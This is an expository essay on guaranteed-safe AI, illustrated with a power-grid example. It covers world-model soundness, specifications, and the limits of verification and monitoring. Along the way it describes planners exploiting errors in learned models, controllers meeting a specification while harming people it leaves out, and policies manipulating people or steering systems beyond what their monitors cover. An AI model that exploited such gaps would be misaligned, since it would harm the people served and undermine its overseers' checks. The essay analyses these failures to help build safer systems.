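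*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner through a fixed, learned model of a robot arm that has to move a cube. When the researchers inspected the planner's failures, they found that the arm would close its gripper beside the cube and miss, while the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better search can't fix this, because the missed grasp works in the model.

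The researchers fixed the model instead. They let the planner act, recorded what happened, including its failures, retrained the model on the recordings and then retrained the planner. They tried this with two learned models:

| World model and task | Planner's score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, easy | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| LeWM, hard | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM, easy | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| PLDM, hard | 66.6% | 84.8% |

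Some of the improvement may come from having more data, so the gains don't measure exploitation exactly. But the imaginary grasps became much rarer with LeWM, the model in which the researchers had found them. They say when exploitation will recur is still an open question. The repair also requires the planner to fail in the real task first. That does little harm when the failure is a dropped cube, but nobody could collect a few hundred large blackouts to improve a model of a power grid.

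Another approach is to restrict the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) tries to improve on an existing policy by testing many sequences of actions in a learned model. The candidates have to be varied enough to include a better action, but implausible actions take the model away from its training data and produce errors that the planner can exploit. The planner therefore draws candidates from around the action that the existing policy would take. *Back on Track* reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. It also makes the planner less likely to find a good plan that is very different from the existing policy.

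Exploitation doesn't always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task. The researchers think this is probably because their planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so errors have little time to build up. They tested this on only one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and they note that models of other environments might be less accurate. Still, the result fits the idea that small errors become dangerous in long plans.

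These experiments show that unsafe or useless policies can outscore good ones when a model is slightly wrong, which is the condition that makes maximizing dangerous. But all the models are meant to predict accurately rather than to over-approximate reality, and no verifier checks the planner's choices before they are carried out, so we can't tell from these results how often this would happen with a carefully built conservative model.

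### A theorem about slightly wrong models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines whether a wrong model can avoid exploitation altogether. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some two policies in the wrong order, so that policy 1 earns more than policy 2 in the model but less in reality. Its main theorem covers any set containing a policy whose probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, every wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value. This remains true if only policies close to the best are allowed.

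The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value in the model and in reality. If the direction of steepest improvement is the same in both for every policy, the model must rank all policies in their true order. If the direction differs for any policy, some small change to that policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality, so the model misranks the policies before and after the change.

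The theorem is a limited problem for guaranteed-safe AI because it concerns expected reward. A conservative model may constantly rank policies wrongly and still never accept an unsafe one. In the version of the drone example where route B's true risk was 0.9%, the model made route B look unusable, which cost the operator money but injured no one. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the ranking mistakes are or whether a search would find them. According to the paper, small, rare mistakes are unlikely to raise meaningful safety concerns.

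To deal with size, it derives a "safe horizon", which is how far ahead an agent can plan before large ranking mistakes become possible. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let ε now stand for the largest ranking mistake the designer will tolerate. No larger mistake is possible as long as the planning horizon is at most

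H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If δ is 0.001 and the designer tolerates a mistake of 0.1, the horizon is about 10.6 steps. For a grid controller that acts every five seconds, that is less than a minute. With a horizon of 100 steps, the formula allows mistakes of up to 9, and the most a policy can earn is 100.

That is close to the 10% loss that (1 − ε)ⁿ gives for an error of 0.001 over 100 steps, but here the guarantee covers every policy. The 0.001 is now δ, the maximum error over all states and actions, so the bound holds however many policies are searched. Such a bound is far harder to establish than an average error on recorded data, because even one rarely visited state in which the model is badly wrong makes δ large.

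### Whether the breaking point can be found in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can find beforehand the point where optimization goes from usually fine to potentially disastrous. They conclude that developers should accept a limit on how strongly they optimize.

The argument starts from two gaps. First, a written objective never quite captures what its designers want. Second, training never quite produces a system that achieves the written objective, because networks have limited capacity, training data are finite and the training process stops short of the best solution. The argument combines these gaps with recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the error (the score minus what people really want) and on the "tail" of a distribution (how common extreme values are).

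If extreme errors are rarer than extremely good results, a very high score mostly indicates a very good result, and optimization stays useful. If they are more common, a very high score mostly indicates a large error, and more optimization is useless or makes the real result worse, in some cases without limit. The table of controllers at the start of this section depends on a similar comparison, since the winner's risk is set by which kind of controller is more common among the highest scores. The argument's last step is that people can't express what they really want mathematically, so they can't know how common extreme errors are and therefore can't tell when optimization will turn harmful.

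The argument is weaker than its conclusion suggests in a few places. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results are proven only "for specific distributional families", and they call the harmful outcome a plausible default without estimating how likely it is. People can also know something about an error without knowing the whole goal. *Dream-MPC* compared predicted with actual returns, and the same comparison could have been used to check for a gap under harder optimization. This works for failures that people can observe and survive, but not for a one-time catastrophe, which is what worries Maier and colleagues most.

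Their argument also applies only partly to verified policies. The gap between the written objective and the trained system doesn't matter if a sound verifier checks the system itself, whatever training produced. Safety also doesn't depend on the task score matching what people want, because the specification sets a separate limit that a high score can't override. A search has no dangerous errors to find if the theorem's premises hold for every accepted policy, but the objection applies in full if they fail for a few. The developer would then need to know how the falsely accepted policies score, and can't, because finding those policies would require knowing where the proof's assumptions are wrong.

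Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or using systems with less capacity. But if nobody can find the breaking point, there is no way to tell whether a given limit lies before or after it. In the drone example, the limit would have to keep route B below 6.25% of trips, and calculating that figure requires the true crash risk, which the model got wrong.

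## The world model must allow everything reality can do

Guaranteed-safe AI requires a world model that over-approximates reality, so that the model has no omissions for a search to exploit. A generous limit on jumps in demand is easy to write down, but most of a power grid is harder to model. Engineers have to simplify the grid before anyone can prove anything about it, and the simplification can itself leave something out.

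### When a simplification is sound

For each state of the grid and each command, the model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The model over-approximates the grid if the true distribution is in that set for every state an accepted controller can reach and every command it can give there. If this holds at each step, it also holds for whole sequences of events, which is what the theorem needs. A single exception makes the model unsound, even if it occurs in a state the grid reaches only once a decade.

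The true state of a grid includes the temperature of every cable, which is far more detail than a verifier can handle. A usable model groups true states into coarse ones, such as "normal" and "strained". Dalrymple and colleagues give a condition for doing this safely and call a model that meets it a *sound abstraction*:

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

- f takes a true state and returns the probability distribution over true states one step later. It has no input for commands, so it describes the grid with one controller already installed.
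- a takes a true state and returns the coarse states that describe it. There may be several, if the coarse states overlap.
- g takes a coarse state and returns a distribution over coarse states one step later. It is the model's version of f.
- ∘ means "followed by" and has to be read from left to right here. The opposite convention, which is more common in mathematics, would feed coarse states into f, and f only accepts true ones.
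- ⪯ has no definition in the paper, but the natural reading is that everything on the left is also on the right.

The left side gives the results of letting the real grid take a step and then simplifying, while the right side gives the results of simplifying first and then letting the model take a step. Every result on the left must also be possible on the right. For example, if a grid that counts as "normal" has a cable about to overheat, the model must allow the grid to go from "normal" to "strained".

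Checking one step is enough, because the condition can be applied repeatedly. For two steps,

f ∘ f ∘ a ⪯ f ∘ a ∘ g ⪯ a ∘ g ∘ g,

where the first comparison replaces the second real step with a model step and the second comparison replaces the first. The same argument covers a year of steps.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for most systems. Suppose every true state has exactly one coarse description. Since g gives a single distribution for "normal", all normal states would need the same chance of becoming strained, but the chances on a mild afternoon in May and a freezing evening in January differ. In the paper's formal definition, a world model avoids this problem by returning a *set* of distributions for each state. If g does the same, "normal" can cover both May and January. The grouping must also not hide dangers, so a coarse state that contains even one large blackout has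 to count as a blackout.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An *interval Markov decision process* is a simple robust Markov decision process that describes such a set by giving each transition a range of probabilities. Once the controller is fixed, a very small model of the grid with steps of one hour might look like this:

| From | To normal | To strained | To large blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
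| Normal | 98–99% | 1–2% | 0 |
| Strained | 60–90% | 10–30% | 1–4 in 10 million |

To find the worst case from "strained", the verifier first gives each destination its minimum probability, which uses about 70% of the total. It then gives as much of the remaining 30% as the ranges allow to the most dangerous destination, then to the next most dangerous. This raises the chance of a blackout to 4 in 10 million and the chance of staying strained to 30%, leaving a 70% chance of returning to normal. From "normal", the worst case is a 2% chance of becoming strained.

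With these values, the grid is strained for about 243 hours a year. At a blackout risk of 4 in 10 million per strained hour, the yearly risk is 0.97 in 10,000, so the controller just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the true chances are 1.5% for becoming strained, 20% for staying strained and 2 in 10 million for a blackout. All three are inside their ranges, so the bound is valid. The real grid is then strained for about 161 hours a year, and its yearly blackout risk is 0.32 in 10,000. The bound is three times the true risk because the model has 1.5 times as many strained hours and twice the hourly blackout risk, and these errors multiply.

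The ranges have to be wide partly because each coarse state covers many true ones. Engineers can narrow them by dividing the grid into finer states, but the number of states grows quickly. With ten bands per quantity, three quantities make 1,000 coarse states and 20 make 100 billion billion.

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* raised this objection, and Dalrymple agreed that there is a tradeoff between computing time and the tightness of the bound. He said interval models can produce, in finite time, sound bounds for systems with continuous states. But he didn't expect existing methods to scale well, and he thought the hard part was finding a good framework for building large world models out of smaller ones.

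### Modelling what people might do

Ranges are harder to find for households than for cables. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a highly accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence. Their Knightian treatment of people uses *nondeterminism*, in which the model gives a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the policy must be safe for all of them.

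Suppose a new tariff makes electricity cheap from 10 pm. Households might spread their consumption over the night, ignore the tariff, or all start charging their cars at exactly 10 pm. Suppose the yearly blackout risk with a particular controller is 0.1 in 10,000 if they spread their consumption, 0.5 in 10,000 if they ignore the tariff, and 5 in 10,000 if they all charge at once. If the set contains all three behaviours, the bound on the risk is 5 in 10,000 and the controller fails verification.

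A *credal set* is less demanding. It's a set of probability distributions, usually one that also contains every mixture of its members. Suppose trials of similar tariffs support two limits: the chance that everyone charges at once is at most 10%, and the chance that households ignore the tariff is at most 60%. The worst distribution in the set uses both limits in full and leaves 30% for spreading:

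0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.83.

The risk is then at most 0.83 in 10,000, and the controller passes. A single best guess of 2%, 40% and 58% would give a risk of only 0.36 in 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the 10% limit. If the chance of everyone charging at once could be 14%, the bound would exceed 1 in 10,000. Surveys of individual households wouldn't settle whether the limit is right, because finding that one household in ten would charge at exactly 10 pm is very different from finding a one-in-ten chance that they all would.

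The list of core problems also uses this kind of uncertainty to discourage manipulation. A policy could control people so that they behave as predicted, and so reduce the list's penalty for changing the course of the world. Dalrymple argues that if the model is very uncertain about what people will do, the best way to limit the worst-case divergence is to leave them alone. A commenter asked how this could work when almost anything a useful policy does will have butterfly effects. The answer depends on the definition of divergence, which the list doesn't give.

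Nondeterminism can't be unlimited, however. A control-room operator can physically disconnect every line. If the model includes that behaviour without limiting its probability, no controller can pass. If the model leaves it out, the proof rests on an assumption about operators that needs evidence.

### How wide the model should be

Widening a model's ranges makes it more likely to be sound, but also raises the bound on the risk. The table shows five versions of the small grid model, with the same true chances as before.

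| Highest chance of becoming strained | Of staying strained | Of a blackout when strained | Bound on yearly risk | Sound? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 15% | 1.5 in 10 million | 0.18 in 10,000 | no | accept |
| 2% | 30% | 4 in 10 million | 0.97 in 10,000 | yes | accept |
| 3% | 40% | 6 in 10 million | 2.5 in 10,000 | yes | reject |
| 10% | 80% | 100 in 10 million | 288 in 10,000 | yes | reject |
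| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes | reject |

Of the four sound models, only the one in the second row is useful, and it overstates the highest hourly blackout risk by just a factor of two. If overstatements multiply in larger systems as they do here, each must be smaller for the model to stay useful. For example, overstating each of ten independent factors by 50% would raise the bound about 58-fold.

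If engineers with the third model gather more evidence about how quickly the grid recovers, they may be able to adopt the narrower ranges in the second row without making the model less sound. But a developer whose controller has just been rejected has a reason to narrow the ranges without evidence, and the verifier will accept the result. Fixing the ranges before anyone sees which controllers pass would reduce this temptation.

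### Where a sound model could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column below adds what could support a claim that each kind is sound.

| Level | World model | Support for soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Comparison with recorded cases |
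| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models written by people | A probabilistic argument, if one of the candidates is true |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' evidence for each assumption |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof, given the laws and the starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | The proof itself |

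Level 5 has the strongest support but very few uses. The verified software layer that Moon and Varshney put around an AI agent comes close to it, since a ban on unauthorized network traffic can hold whatever happens in the rest of the world. But no useful controller can prevent blackouts in every possible world, because in some of them all the power lines fail at once.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high for many of them. An engineer's equation for how a cable heats up may be excellent, but unless someone has derived it from physics with a bound on its error, its soundness depends on expert judgment, as at Level 3.

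Language models can write world models as readable programs, which would make large world models much easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues think these programs could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. An auditor can challenge a line that limits jumps in demand to 5%, but will find it much harder to notice that the program has no line about ice on the cables.

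A model derived from physics would be best supported. Current theories are extremely accurate for ordinary conditions, and the specification can require that the system never leave those conditions. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation such a model would need. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stacking approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as particles. But even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on what human cells are like. Engineers would have to measure those starting conditions or put safe ranges around them.

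A single system can combine several levels, perhaps with proofs about its sensors and much weaker models of its users. The overall guarantee is then only as well supported as the weakest part it relies on. For the grid, that part is probably the model of how households and operators behave.

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture depended on an assumption he called the *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis*. It holds that developers can train a world model that only describes and predicts, and that covers the critical dynamics accurately enough to get humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development. It also holds that a group of people can fully understand this model in the way people understand existing science, where no one person needs to know everything.

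He considered the hypothesis plausible but speculative. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, shows that planning and modelling can be separated, but its designers didn't train the model to be interpretable. The hypothesis also requires sufficient accuracy and understanding, which don't guarantee that a model is sound. Scientists can understand a model well and still not know which rare effects it leaves out.

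### Learning a cautious model from data

A system could keep many theories of the world, instead of one model that is certain to include the truth, and judge actions by the most pessimistic theories that still fit the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove bounds on the risk of harm for such systems. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If nobody knows which member is correct, a proposed action is certain to be safe enough only if even the most worried member thinks so.

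Some theories become less credible as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives each theory an updated probability, called its *posterior*, in proportion to how plausible it was at the start (its *prior*) and how well it predicted the data.

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the system finds the theory whose posterior probability multiplied by its predicted probability of harm is largest. After enough data, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the independence assumption fails for an AI agent that changes its surroundings.

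Bengio and colleagues therefore also prove bounds that don't need independence. Let p be the posterior of the true theory and h the probability of harm it predicts for an action. The product p × h can't be higher than the largest such product among all the theories, so h is at most that largest product divided by p. Nobody knows p, but 1/p is a supermartingale, like the certificates for grid controllers, so it doesn't grow on average. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, p never falls below δ times the true theory's prior. Substituting this minimum for p gives

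h ≤ (largest product) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

This bound can easily be vacuous. Suppose there are 1,000 theories with equal priors and δ is 1%. If one theory still has its original probability of 0.1% and predicts a 10% chance of harm, the upper bound on the risk is 1,000%.

A tighter version first removes the least credible theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never removed. In that case, the highest risk predicted by any remaining theory is a valid upper bound on the true risk.

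Suppose five theories started with equal priors of 20%, δ is 5% and α is 0.5%, which is low enough.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.01% | yes |
| 2 | 25% | 0.02% | yes |
| 3 | 4% | 1% | yes |
| 4 | 0.9% | 30% | yes |
| 5 | 0.1% | 90% | no |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is a 0.4% chance of harm. The cautious bound is 30%, because theory 4 is still on the list. A system with a limit of 1% would take the action if it used the average and reject it if it used the bound.

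With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all times and all proposed actions at once, so searching through more actions doesn't make a false bound more likely. The remaining theories in effect form an over-approximate world model learned from data.

The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero, and it covers only a countable collection of theories (one that could be written as a list, even an endless one). If the true theory is missing, the posterior can concentrate on the closest available theories, which may understate the risk. A larger collection makes this less likely but also makes the bound more cautious. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 1%, α has to be below 1 in 100 million, so even a theory with a tiny posterior can block an action.

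Bengio and colleagues tested this in a toy problem with ten possible actions and up to 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, and each episode lasted at most 25 steps. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With a very low α, the system rejected almost everything, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. A high α let through many dangerous actions, and the estimated risk was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. Moderate values performed about as well as simply averaging the theories. With 1,024 equal priors, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below about 1 in 20,000, which is in the overcautious range.

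Bengio and colleagues list several problems that would have to be solved before anyone could use the method in practice. One is how to limit the overcaution, perhaps by having a mentor show the agent harmless ways to act. Another is that complete theories of the world are too large to search, so they would like bounds based on partial explanations of what could go wrong. The most serious for a maximizer is that neural networks would have to estimate the probabilities. They ask how to make sure the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator. The theorem permits unlimited search against exact probabilities but doesn't cover search against a network's errors.

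### Accurate or exact

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing tool Hypothesis, thinks formal verification is useful as one approach among several. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that adding a world model doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

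Hatfield-Dodds's main example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence they make is safe for people. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they can't yet write a model that covers all its possible interactions with a new sequence.

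A related objection is that predicting exactly how a virus will affect a person could require measuring the starting state of that person's body in far more detail than is now possible. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that a model has to be accurate but not exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. It might be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. Because this test is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

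This answers the objection about starting conditions, since a bound can cover every possible body without anyone measuring one, but it doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds. To be sound, the virus test needs a complete list of surface proteins, a reliable upper bound on how strongly each pair can interact, and evidence that viruses can't enter by any other route. A sequence could also be dangerous without infecting anyone, for example by coding for a toxin. The reply shows that the model can be much simpler than a human body, but someone still has to show that the simpler model leaves out no important danger.

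Good performance isn't enough to establish that a world model allows everything reality can do. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that represented the contact between the ball and the paddle's soft rubber with a few extra springs. The approximation was good enough for practical play, but it had no certified limit on its error. Many engineering models lack such a limit, and they can't support a proof about the real system until someone provides one.

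Dalrymple and colleagues also answer people who think the world is too complex to model. They point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true or the resulting bound useful.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so a world that contains such a system must be predictable enough to model. But attacking requires less predictability than proving safety. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier needs a bound that covers everything an accepted policy might cause. For example, someone can predict that a lit match will start a forest fire without being able to prove that a campsite is safe.

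The disagreement is narrower for engineered systems. Even supporters of the approach think it suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because the science is better understood and the behaviour of many people can be averaged. A sound and useful model of these systems seems possible, though difficult to build. For an AI that talks to people and can influence what they believe, nobody has explained how a model could set limits on what people might do that are both true and tight enough to be useful.

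### What monitoring adds and concedes

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing control to a backup if any appear. They also suggest approving a policy for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Shorter periods are easier to verify and give engineers regular chances to correct the model.

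Monitoring would be unnecessary if the model were certain to be sound, so recommending it concedes that the guarantee is conditional. Let δ be the risk that the proof allows. The total risk is then at most

δ + P(reality leaves the model and the backup fails to prevent harm).

Suppose δ is 1 in 10,000 a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that reality does something the model doesn't allow. The monitor and backup then have to prevent harm in 99% of those cases to keep the second term down to 1 in 10,000. The proof doesn't establish either percentage, and a maximizer may raise the first by steering the grid into unfamiliar states.

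A monitor works best for assumptions that the system tests often. In the worst case the small grid model allows, the grid is strained for about 243 hours a year on average. If engineers counted 400 strained hours in one year, they would have strong evidence that the model was wrong, possibly before any blackout occurred.

The assumption that blackouts happen in at most 4 in 10 million strained hours is much harder to monitor. To confirm it with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 7.5 million strained hours without a blackout, which would take about 47,000 years at the true rate of 161 strained hours a year. A single blackout would be some evidence against the assumption, but by then the harm would have happened.

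The *black-box simplex* architecture reduces how much the model has to cover. An advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. If it could not, the backup takes over at once. The model of the advanced controller's behaviour therefore has to be sound for only a few seconds ahead.

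For the grid, this could make the task much easier, since demand can change only so much in ten seconds. But the backup's safety proof still needs a sound model of everything that could happen after it takes over. The design also works only if harm becomes visible in time to act. An overloaded line may give several minutes' warning, but a controller that gradually makes households depend on it may give none until the backup can no longer run the grid.

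## The specification must rule out every unacceptable outcome

Even a sound world model describes only what can happen on the grid. Someone still has to write down which sequences of events are unacceptable, and the guarantee fails if they miss one that an accepted controller can cause.

### Excluding catastrophes without encoding values

The theorem requires S ⊆ G, meaning that every course of events that satisfies the specification is acceptable. S can be a tiny part of G. Encoding all human values would also require S to equal G and the courses within G to be ranked, so that a system could tell a wonderful outcome from a tolerable one. "Complete specification" could describe a specification that meets either standard, but safety depends only on S ⊆ G.

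Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which means having no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything people might want in all contexts. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. The handwritten rules at Level 6 cover comprehensive safety and take much more effort. Only Level 7 requires a theory of human values.

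The level a specification needs to reach on this scale depends on what the policy can affect. For a machine that should only allow logins with the right credentials, a Level 3 rule may cover nearly everything that matters. A grid controller can hurt people in many more ways, and an agent acting freely in the economy would need something like Level 6.

### Conditions that are sufficient but not necessary

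The blackout rule for the grid allowed a controller to cut off one hospital every night. The engineers could add a rule about hospitals, but they would also need rules for home dialysis machines, traffic lights, and everything else that could cause unacceptable harm if it lost power. If they forgot one, the controller could still cause that harm without violating the specification.

A more promising strategy is to find a simple condition that is sufficient for safety, even if it isn't necessary. Suppose the rule is that no customer may lose power for more than ten minutes a day. This protects the hospital, the dialysis patients and the traffic lights without mentioning them, provided that all of them can tolerate ten minutes without power. Whoever writes the rule therefore doesn't need to know every reason why people need electricity. The rule also forbids harmless things, such as switching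 off an empty warehouse for an afternoon, so it costs some money.

Such conditions can easily become too strict. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the condition that an AI system should have no incentive to influence or learn about any part of the outside world. That would prevent many disasters, but no grid controller could satisfy it.

It often helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, or therefore fully specify what a self-driving car's camera software should do. But "the car doesn't hit anything" is about distances and speeds, which are much easier to formalize. Driving rules can also conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. One of the paper's examples therefore uses a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, and gives the backup system a shorter list of core rules. The ranking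 becomes part of the specification, so a mistake in it could make an unacceptable choice count as correct.

Some concepts are so hard to define that developers may want neural networks to learn them from examples. At Level 4, the top of the specification is written in logic, but neural networks determine whether a term such as "injured" applies to a physical situation. A proof can then show only that the network will never label anyone as injured. If the network mislabels some unusual injuries, a maximizer may find policies that cause them, just as planners find the errors in learned world models. Learning a whole reward function from human choices has the further problem that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions.

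### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture relied on this strategy working at the largest scale. He called the assumption the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, where "deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden. It holds that there is a set of features of finite courses of events such that:

- people can understand the features;
- each feature takes a value of 0 or less;
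- if all the values are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably survive;
- available technology can bring all of them to 0 with high probability.

An example that Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, give is that you don't need to understand music to know that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. As a feature, this could be

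f = min(0, 80 − loudest level in decibels).

A concert that peaks at 75 decibels scores 0, and one that peaks at 95 scores −15. Making the concert quieter than 80 decibels doesn't raise the score further, and the feature doesn't measure how good the music is.

The rule works because scientists understand the way loud sounds damage ears, but people can also lose their hearing through infections or certain drugs. To satisfy the hypothesis, a specification meant to protect hearing from a capable AI system would need a feature for each cause, or one that covered them all.

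*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* raises the objection that no finite set of rules would be enough. A finite set can rule out infinitely many outcomes, just as a single limit on loudness excludes infinitely many sounds. The difficulty is knowing that the features cover every route to disaster, including routes nobody has thought of. No verifier can check this, because verifiers check claims inside the model, and "people can be reasonably confident" is a judgment about the specification.

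Dalrymple was optimistic partly because he needed the rules to work for only a short time. According to Kolly and Segerie, he thought it was feasible to find conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better was available, but that relying on them for decades could be risky. A long deployment gives a policy more time to reach situations that the people writing the rules never considered.

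Dalrymple's main candidate for the features was *boundaries*, which Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had worked on formalizing. An AI system would have to respect the boundary between a person and the rest of the world, whatever that person valued. In comments on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as davidad, Dalrymple explains that a boundary divides a causal model, not physical space. An action pierces someone's boundary if it makes the simplified model of that person less accurate than before, relative to a model that allows any influence to cross the boundary.

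In his answers to some test cases, ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but a sound that causes injury does. Walling someone in with concrete probably does too, because people can normally walk to the next street. If the person is already effectively imprisoned, though, adding more concrete doesn't count, because it makes the model's predictions no worse. Failing to help someone never counts, so he thinks the specification also needs a few positive goals, such as supplying water and food and keeping the atmosphere fit for people.

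Boundaries would also rule out some good things. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that Dalrymple expected the architecture probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, which happens inside the boundary, but could be used against violence and pandemics. Such exclusions are acceptable in a sufficient condition for safety. A more serious worry is that the specification would rule out everything useful. Dalrymple thinks the plan is most likely to fail by producing an AI system that does nothing, though he thinks people could probably specify some valuable tasks without causing paralysis. He suggests robots that install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script.

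### Harms the model leaves out

A specification can refer only to what the world model represents. If the grid model tracks the load in each district but not in each building, the engineers can't write a rule about hospitals. A district at 95% of its normal load could be one where everyone has dimmed the lights or one where the hospital has no power. The model represents both as the same state, so the specification must permit both or forbid both.

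The model can still be sound, since its predictions may cover everything that really happens to district loads. But completeness also requires it to track enough to tell whether a hospital has lost power. Forbidding every state in which a hospital might be without power would be safe, but then the load in a district could never fall, and probably no controller would pass.

A specification that uses a broad concept such as "harm" needs an especially detailed model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many kinds of facts. They consider instead forbidding the chatbot to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts.

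In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple says that specifying the absence of a catastrophe is hard mostly because it requires connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. He proposes having roughly human-level AI systems formalize much of science, from quantum chemistry to the atmosphere, along with the links between levels of description. People could then write "the air stays breathable" in a specification, and the phrase would have a precise physical meaning.

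Another proposal on the same list is to show people simulated consequences of a plan so that they can notice safety properties they forgot to write down. The policy wouldn't be optimized for their reactions, so no policy would gain by fooling them. This could catch the controller that cuts off a hospital, but only if the simulation includes hospitals. The district model leaves them out, so viewers of a simulation built from it would see nothing wrong.

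### Whole courses of events

Suppose the specification requires only that every customer have power at midnight. A controller could cut off a town at 6 p.m., save money through the evening peak and restore power at 11:59. *A list of core AI safety problems* recommends judging entire trajectories, including the actions taken along the way, because a specification that checks only the final state may allow any means of reaching it.

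Engineers can turn some rules about trajectories back into rules about states by adding memory to the state. If the state includes a counter of the minutes each customer has spent without power today, the midnight check can read the counter. But someone has to decide in advance what to record. A history of outages alone wouldn't show whether the controller or a storm caused them, but one that also included the controller's commands could.

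A complete specification must also cover the condition in which the policy leaves the grid, for instance by requiring that a known backup controller could run it safely from then on. If a specification covers only one year, the cheapest controller may skip maintenance whose absence will cause failures in month 13. Every possible course of events during the year would satisfy the specification, but the engineers would be left with a grid about to collapse.

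Some requirements can't be checked by looking at a single history. For example, whether a controller "treats two neighbourhoods alike if they have the same needs" depends on what it would have done if the neighbourhoods had been swapped. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such requirements, known as *hyperproperties*, and for questions about what would have happened otherwise. The theorem would have to be restated to cover them, because its set S contains single histories. This matters for proposals that compare an AI system's effects with what would have happened without it.

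### What optimization does to whatever is left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whose work Dalrymple and colleagues cite on Goodhart's law, analysed scores that leave out some of the attributes people value. If all the attributes compete for shared resources, optimizing the score drives the omitted ones down. A simple version of the argument needs three assumptions:

1. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources that can raise a scored one.
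2. The score always rises when a scored attribute does, with no point at which more stops counting.
3. The search finds the best option available.

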